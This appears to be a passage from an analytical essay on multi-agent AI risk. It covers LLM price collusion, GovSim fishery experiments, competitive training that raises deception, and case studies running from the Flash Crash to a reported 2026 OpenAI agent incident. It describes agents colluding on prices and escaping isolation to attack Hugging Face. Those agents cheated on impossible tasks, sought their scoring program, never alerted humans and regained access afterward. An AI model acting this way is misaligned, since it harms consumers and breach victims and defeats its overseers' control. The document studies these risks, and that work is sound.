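Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit it, so companies seemed unlikely to use it to set prices. Language models avoid both problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into almost the same market for 300 periods. After each period, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion and no hint that the competitor was a computer program.

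Each unit cost 1 to make. If the two firms charged $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sold

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where the final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. In a single round of competition, both firms would charge 1.47 and earn about 22. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. But if both firms charge 1.92, either can raise its profit from 34 to 41 by cutting its price to 1.65, which leaves the other with about 20. High prices can therefore last only if a firm that cuts its price can expect its rival to retaliate.

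Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts (the instructions to the model). The first prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second stated that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits were close to the monopoly level with the first prompt, and the average price with the second was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

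One reason may be that the agents planned to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked it for a new price. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so it explains only part of the behaviour.

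In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment 21 times with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive price, and profits were roughly halfway to the monopoly level. The effect was weaker than it had been with GPT-4 two years earlier.

In these experiments, the two sellers were copies of the same model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise immediate profit.

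| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
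| Five patient agents | 3% |

Making one of the two sellers short-sighted more than halved the markup, so one firm's choice matters a great deal in a market this small. Three sellers kept prices even higher than two, but collusion did not last with five. In the race between AI developers, by contrast, adding teams usually raises the danger.

Language models can also collude without raising a common price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market between them. If agents can talk to each other, they may form an open cartel. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which the agents' only goal was to maximise their total profit, and they could choose to use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to agree on minimum prices. An inspector could read those messages, but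 would find no agreement between the agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

### A lake shared by five agents

Overfishing is a standard example of conflict, because each boat gains from a larger catch but all of them lose when the fish run out. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

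Each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 tons in the first month and recovers to 80. It falls to 20 in the second month and recovers to 40, and in the third month the fish are gone. If one agent cuts its catch to the sustainable 10 tons, the lake is still empty in the third month. By the counterfactual test, this is an emergent risk. But one agent could save the lake by catching only 2 tons while the others took 12, so the test's result depends on how much that agent is willing to give up.

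Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times on each problem. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted twelve months. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the others never succeeded, and the smaller ones usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

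These results come from models of 2024 and earlier, so they shouldn't be read as the limit of what AI agents can do now. The larger models already did much better than the smaller ones. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. If they are right, testing a single agent's arithmetic and planning would have revealed much of the problem, and better models should have less of it. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, foresight helps keep prices high.

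Survival improved when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. However, the wording in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) shows that this prompt also told the agents the exact amount above which the resource would shrink. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing this threshold rather than from the moral reasoning.

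Letting the agents talk to one another also reduced overuse by 21%. Agents that can negotiate can protect a fishery, but they can also form a cartel more easily. Whether people should want agents to talk to one another depends on the situation the agents are in.

Piatti and colleagues also gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to establish a sustainable pattern, then added a selfish newcomer. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch per agent fell by almost half. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

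Researchers are still extending GovSim. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in the same simulation and cites other 2026 work on elected leaders and on reputation as ways to keep agents cooperating.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

The agents that shared a lake or set prices kept the same underlying model throughout. Competition can also change the models themselves, if developers train them on whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to succeed in three simulated contests and measured what else changed:

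| Contest | Gain from training | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harmful changes appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. All the figures are relative increases, so the largest is less alarming if the starting level was low. If one post in a hundred contained disinformation before training, almost three would afterwards.

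This is a laboratory version of Christiano's argument that people get what they measure. It also complicates Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI to a domesticated species, because the simulated audience did the selecting in these contests, and deception was part of what won its approval.

The replicator rule, under which sellers copy one another in proportion to sales, gives a rough idea of the effect such an advantage could have. If 1% of sellers start with the more deceptive model and it raises their sales by 6.3%, the model would reach half the market after about 75 rounds of copying. This assumes that customers never find out about the deception. If they do, and sellers lose more sales than the 6.3% they gained, selection would favor the less deceptive model.

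In this experiment, unlike the pricing experiments, a tester could look for faults in each trained model separately by checking its advertisements against the facts. A test done before the competitive training would miss these faults, so a company that updates its model on each week's sales would have to repeat the test after every update.

### How few agents can change a convention

Conventions matter for long-term planning because they can last after everyone has forgotten how they began. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how groups of AI agents form conventions and how many agents it takes to overturn one. The second question is especially relevant to the distinction between risks from actors' choices and risks from system dynamics, because the answer shows when a few actors can decide the outcome for everyone.

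In the game Ashery and colleagues used, two agents from a population of 24 met at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population. The researchers tested four models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers did 20 to 40 runs per model.

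Every model's populations settled on a single name, and all but the Llama 2 populations did so within 15 rounds. The same happened with 200 agents and with 26 letters. Nobody had told the agents to reach a general agreement or rewarded them for doing so.

The populations also favoured particular names when individual agents did not. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third meeting, however, the chance of picking M was 56%, and later meetings strengthened the bias. This happened because agents responded unevenly to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, and then played Q and met M, next chose M in 85% of cases, but when the letters were swapped, it chose Q in only 45%.

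Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that already agreed on one name and added committed agents that always used the other. The whole population switched to the other name only when the number of committed agents passed a tipping point. Earlier experiments with people had found a tipping point of about 25% of the group, and theoretical models had predicted one between 10% and 40%.

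For language models, the tipping point ranged from 2% (one agent) in Llama 3 populations of 48 to 67% (16 agents, a majority) in Llama 2 populations of 24. For each model, the name that populations tended to favour was harder to displace than the other. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured name abandoned it even without any committed agents.

The same game can therefore present either kind of risk. When one agent in 48 can change the convention, whoever controls that agent can decide the outcome. When the change takes 16 agents out of 24, no single agent can cause it, but one person might run all 16, or might slip text into the inputs of other people's agents, a danger that Ashery and colleagues point out. Planners assessing such a system should count the people who control the agents, because the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how many people would have to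 choose differently.

Applying the 2% figure to any other system would be a mistake, because these models date from 2023 and 2024, the names had no consequences outside the game, and neither name was better than the other. Agents might be much slower to give up a convention that protected them, or one their developers had trained them to follow. The wide range matters more than either end of it, because it shows that nobody can assume the human figure of 25% when deciding how many hostile agents a system can tolerate.

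### Artificial games and identical copies

All these experiments are far simpler than the settings that concern planners. No new companies enter the two-seller market, and agents that agree on a letter face no consequences from their choice. But this simplicity may also understate the danger. Fish and colleagues blocked every channel except prices, while companies may give their agents many more ways to communicate. The experiments show that harm can arise without instructions to cause it, but judging how often it does requires evidence from pricing software in real markets.

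Another objection is that most groups consisted of identical copies, which can easily behave alike. Keppo and colleagues' results partly support this, since differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion. But a difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also paired agents that had different prompts, and both still charged more than the competitive price.

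Models from different companies may also be more alike than they look. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports on a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to use for important work. Experiments with groups of near-copies are therefore fairly realistic.

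The results also depend on the prompts. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports that agents in a two-seller market behaved differently in English and in Portuguese. When Fish and colleagues had agents bid against each other in auctions, changing one sentence of the prompt removed nearly all the collusion. Average profits were 11.5% of the item's value with a reminder that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% with a reminder that higher bids win more often.

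This weakens any claim that language models will always collude, but a shopkeeper could still raise prices unintentionally by writing an innocent-looking instruction. It is also hard to predict which instructions will help. Fish and colleagues told pricing agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should in theory make collusion harder, but the average price only fell from 1.69 to 1.68. Keppo and colleagues did eliminate collusion by making both agents fully short-sighted, and their GPT-5-mini agents responded to direct instructions to avoid collusion. However, El and Zou's instructions to be truthful failed under the pressure of competitive training.

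Changing the rules for everyone usually reduces the harm but rarely eliminates it. Having five sellers brought the price close to the competitive level, while giving one of two sellers less data left it 7% above that level. Discussion reduced overfishing but didn't end it. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies the idea more directly, using public rules to govern agents in the kind of market that language models had previously divided among themselves. Such rules have an advantage over correcting one agent because they still apply when a company replaces its model.

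### Testing agents alone and together

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon have to interact. Such tests could easily have missed the collusion on prices. When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it found the monopoly price in all three runs, which is what its owner would want. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. Both results would reassure a firm buying the model, but neither shows how the model behaves when it has a competitor.

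In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." The warning is correct, but tests of single agents can still be useful. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) define behaviour as emergent if nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of the separate components. The bias towards the letter M hardly meets this strict definition, because Ashery and colleagues traced it by giving one agent various made-up histories and recording its replies.

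It is hard to know which histories to try. When two agents each choose between two letters, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so five past meetings have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible histories. With ten letters, a meeting has 100 possible outcomes, and five meetings have $100^5$, or ten billion, possible histories. With that many, running the whole group is much easier than checking every history, and it produces the histories that actually occur.

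Group tests in which agents check one another have a weakness, because AI reviewers built on similar models are likely to fail together, like the copies of one model that replaced ten commanders in the coup scenario. Gradient Institute therefore advises treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm a failure could do. Their advice is for a single organisation that controls all its agents. No company has that control over a market or a public network, where its agents will meet others it has never seen. Even agents meant to work alone may need group tests, since Gradient Institute reports that in 2026 some such agents found one another inside AI companies and began to cooperate without being told to.

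## Incidents with systems in use

Investigators of real incidents have to estimate what would have happened without one of the participants. They can use evidence such as how the same firm behaved on another day, or what the other participants did when one refused. A few incidents with automated systems left fairly good evidence of this kind.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Shortly after 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Investors traded more than 300 securities at prices over 60% above or below their value moments earlier, with some shares selling for a penny and others for \$100,000.

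*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, begins its explanation with a mutual fund company's single order to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about \$4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume, measured over the previous minute, regardless of price.

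High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They soon wanted to get rid of them and began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if the extra trading is only the same contracts changing hands. Futures prices stopped falling when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

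The fund's choice of method mattered a great deal by the counterfactual test. The same company had sold as many contracts within the previous year without a crash. It spread that sale over more than five hours and took account of price and time, while the sale in May took about 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because fears about Greek debt had made markets nervous in May. The order also wasn't enough by itself to cause the crash, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the safeguard stopped trading, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were recovering.

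In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before to examine how the traders interacted. They classified 16 of some 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and found that this group traded the same way during the crash as it had beforehand. A regulator looking for misconduct by a fast trader would therefore have found little to correct. If one of the 16 had stayed away, the other 15 would probably have traded the contracts among themselves in much the same way.

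In April 2015, five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. They alleged that his false sell orders that day totalled between \$170 million and \$200 million, at least a fifth of all sell orders waiting in that market. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served and a year of home detention.

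His guilt doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. He had spoofed on many other days when no crash followed, and he switched off his main spoofing program shortly before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and attributed it more to the fund's order and the state of the market that day.

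A planner who blamed the fund for the flash crash of May 2010 would want brokers to limit how fast a program can sell. One who blamed Sarao would want more prosecutions, and one who blamed the interaction between trading programs would want automatic pauses. US authorities acted on all three concerns. The SEC introduced pauses for individual shares in June 2010, Congress explicitly banned spoofing in July, and the SEC required brokers in November to check orders before they reached the market.

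The evidence is strongest for the pauses, because the five-second halt seems to have worked without anyone knowing who was selling or why. Pauses are also useful when no one is at fault. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and fell back within about twelve minutes, and the regulators who investigated found no single cause.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In laboratory markets, pricing programs can keep prices high without instructions to collude. Germany's petrol stations made it possible to test whether this also happens in real markets. Stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority since 2013, and automatic pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

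Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to fuel stations' margins, the gap between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel, when stations adopted pricing software. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted at about the same time.

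| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No clear change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No clear change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | 28% higher |

Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average among all stations with competitors. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would cost drivers just over an extra 2 cents a litre.

The software probably didn't raise margins just by estimating demand better than a manager does, because a station without rivals would then have gained too, and it didn't. The timing also suggests that the programs were learning not to undercut each other, because margins in the two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

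Other changes that coincided with the software are harder to rule out. Owners might adopt it where they already expect profits to rise. Assad and colleagues addressed this by using each brand's decisions across its whole network, which are less likely to depend on conditions in one street. A brand could still have brought in new managers or pricing targets at the same time. The method must also have misclassified some stations, but this is a weaker objection because random errors of that sort would usually make an effect look smaller.

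Although the harm comes from interaction, either station could probably end it by giving up the software, since margins didn't rise when only one of the two used it. The counterfactual test therefore gives a large $p - p_i$ for both. Neither has a reason to give up the software, because both earn more when both use it. A station that did so would help only the drivers in its own neighbourhood, and thousands of other stations would keep using it.

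So a planner would do better to look for an actor that deals with many stations. A supplier that sells to both rivals in a town could test how two copies of its program behave together, and a competition authority could require the test. Ordinary cartel law would be enough if the owners had secretly agreed on prices, but if the programs had learned by themselves, there would be no agreement to find.

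### An espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign whose operators intended to cause harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. The company judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a small number of them.

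Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That assumes Claude's work was good, but it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check the results.

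These organisations would not have faced the campaign if the group, or whoever gave it orders, had decided against it. Competition between firms and feedback between programs are not needed to explain it. The campaign is therefore a much clearer case of actor-choice risk than the Flash Crash, and it supports measures aimed at particular people, such as sanctions and account closures. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified the organisations affected.

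Someone could instead blame Anthropic, whose safeguards failed to stop GTG-1002, or the technology, which made such work cheaper. Better safeguards would have helped with this model, but a well-funded group can switch to another model, and a state that wants the information can give the job to another group. Over several years, the security of likely targets may therefore matter more than catching GTG-1002. Anthropic expected less experienced and poorly funded groups to become capable of similar attacks. If it is right, there will be many more actors to watch.

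The 80–90% figure deserves some caution. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica quoted security specialists who doubted that attackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check its estimate. These doubts are about how much the AI contributed and have little bearing on whether people chose to attack.

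### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, without internet access, but some found ways to communicate and get online. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

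Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

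More agents quickly joined the attack once it looked promising. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted the method on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents that arrived later joined almost at once.

Few agents seem to have joined because another agent ordered them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with one or more motives for each. The model classified 97 as wanting access to, or information about, the program that would score their work, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

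The agents were interested in the scoring program because of a mistake. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the program would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without involving Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents made this mistake, as can happen when actors rely on the same evidence.

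### One agent, the group and the developer

One agent refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious, but the attack continued without it. Many others recognised that they were exceeding their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Even the agents with the largest roles may have been replaceable. The founder of the main message board didn't know that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. One prominent coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it mostly organised other attempts to cheat and was not a main leader of the attack. The agent that found how to get data from Hugging Face is harder to judge, since nobody knows how soon another would have found a way. According to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated training run had already gained unauthorised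 use of Hugging Face accounts in May, so other agents were also capable of trying.

Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped. Activity fell sharply, but it is impossible to tell whether the attack had depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary participants stopped with them. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring program.

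The group did things a single agent couldn't have done. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. Others kept shared tools running and passed on their notes before their time ran out. The group was also hard to break up. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and OpenAI erased one when it rebuilt an internal service on 6 July. By 8 July, agents had set up new ones. This is an example of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, at least over a few days.

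A large group is likely to include at least one careless actor, and by the same arithmetic it could have been likely to produce at least one warning. If each of 1,200 agents had had a 0.1% chance of alerting a person, independently of the others, the chance of at least one warning would have been about 70%. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. A channel for reporting problems to people, with training to use it, might therefore be an inexpensive precaution, though near-identical agents could all fail to use it.

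OpenAI had more control over the outcome than any agent or group of agents. It had trained its internal research model to persist and to work with other agents. During training, some agents gained from improvised communication, which reinforced the habit. The company also gave the agents problems they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, OpenAI reports. The company had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them.

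OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity disabled the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

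Stopping the tests in late June would very probably have prevented this attack. By the counterfactual test, the incident was therefore close to an emergent risk among the agents and an actor-choice risk for the developer. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the message board, so a different person on call might well have given the same advice. Blaming the person on call would therefore be too simple, as it was with the operator in Tempe. The company now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also claims that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

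Different explanations of the agents' motives also suggest different precautions. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, which suggests guarding the solutions better. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents wanted to understand the scoring program, which suggests removing impossible tasks or letting agents report them without penalty. Removing impossible tasks would help under either explanation, since an agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for the solution or study the scoring program.

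Correcting only the research model might not be enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of an OpenAI service. OpenAI owned all the agents and the computers they ran on, so it could respond by itself. It stopped all training of the research model on 25 July. If the agents on such a board belonged to twenty companies, no developer could shut the board down by stopping only its own agents.

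### What becomes public

Outsiders could study the Flash Crash and the petrol stations because exchanges record every trade and German law requires stations to report their prices. Incidents inside AI companies also leave records, but the companies usually decide who sees them. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. A similar incident without an outside victim might never have become public.

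The first accounts can also be badly wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) described models searching Hugging Face for answers to a test. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the investigators' count of agents with an earlier belief that one or two were responsible. A planner who drew lessons in July would have studied a single misbehaving agent instead of a group.

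Even the later investigation had narrow terms. OpenAI set the period and could remove non-public information from the text. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model themselves, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that they worried a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

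According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically, with independent investigation of the worst. Until they do, nobody can tell which kind of incident is more common by counting the published ones. Companies find it more embarrassing to report misbehaviour by their own agents than attacks by outsiders, whom they can blame, so cases like GTG-1002 may be overrepresented in the public record.

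The incidents are also much smaller than the dangers that concern long-term planners. The futures market recovered within the hour, and Hugging Face kept running. The absence of anything worse is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI had been 17% every year since 2010, there would still have been about a 5% chance of avoiding one for sixteen years. The real risk has presumably changed as AI systems became more capable, so the early years are even less informative about the coming ones.

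In each of the sudden cases, someone could still step in from outside. An exchange stopped trading, Anthropic closed accounts, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had worked hard to get around automatic security checks, but when their access ended, the agents whose reactions Wijk and colleagues describe either waited for it to return or told the others it was gone. A system determined to keep its power would behave differently, and none of these incidents shows how well people would cope with one.

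## What one competitor's restraint has changed

An exchange or a hosting company could stop the sudden incidents from outside, but in a race between great powers or large companies, a slowdown usually has to start with one of the competitors. That slowdown reduces the danger for everyone if the others follow, but if they don't, it may mainly change who is in the lead.

### Restraint in 1914 and 1962

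On 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Tsar Nicholas II approved the general mobilisation of the Russian army. That evening he received a telegram from Wilhelm II of Germany and cancelled the order. He wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but his generals warned that this would disrupt their plans for fighting Germany as well. The next day he gave in and ordered general mobilisation again. Germany, which planned to defeat France before Russia's slower railways could bring its whole army to the front, declared war on Russia on 1 August.

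The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on railway mobilisation timetables. Fritz Fischer blamed Germany's leaders, who he believed had knowingly risked a European war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railways to illustrate structural causes, but acknowledge that scholars still debate how much the railways mattered.

One episode gives some support to both sides. On 1 August, Wilhelm wrongly believed that Britain would stay neutral if Germany left France alone, and asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general in charge of the railways later published a detailed argument that the army could have done it. If he was right, Moltke had presented a choice as a necessity. But in 1913 Moltke's staff had stopped updating their plan for an eastern deployment, so Wilhelm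 had worse options that day than he would have had two years earlier.

One person's refusal seems to have mattered much more on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew was out of contact with Moscow and didn't know whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, recalled decades later that the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm him. Other veterans doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

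On the usual account, three officers had to agree to a launch, and Arkhipov was one of them. If each of three officers independently has a 50% chance of wanting to fire, all three agree to fire only 12.5% of the time. If any one of them could fire alone, the chance of a launch would be 87.5%. AI developers are closer to the second case, because each can train a model without the others' consent.

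Arkhipov's refusal also left the crisis as dangerous as before, because three other submarines in his group carried nuclear torpedoes and he was not aboard them. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did more to reduce the danger of later crises, since it made misunderstandings easier to correct no matter who was in command.

### Rules for every maker of CFCs

In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. Only a few other countries did the same, and world production rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. The American ban removed one large source of CFCs and showed that spray cans could work without them, but it could not protect the ozone layer by itself.

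The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed the incentives for everyone. Its members agreed to cut production on a common schedule and restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its markets. From 1990, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the cuts. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have since phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty covers.

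According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an agreement of this kind needs a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them, and the political means to punish cheating. The Protocol had all of these to a fair degree. The chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. An agreement on AI may lack this advantage, because an AI company that gives up its lead has no obvious substitute to sell.

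### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which competes mainly with OpenAI and Google, adopted a voluntary safety policy in September 2023. It committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave its reason in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The overall risk depends on many developers, it argued, so if a careful one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same argument to Time magazine, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",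 as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

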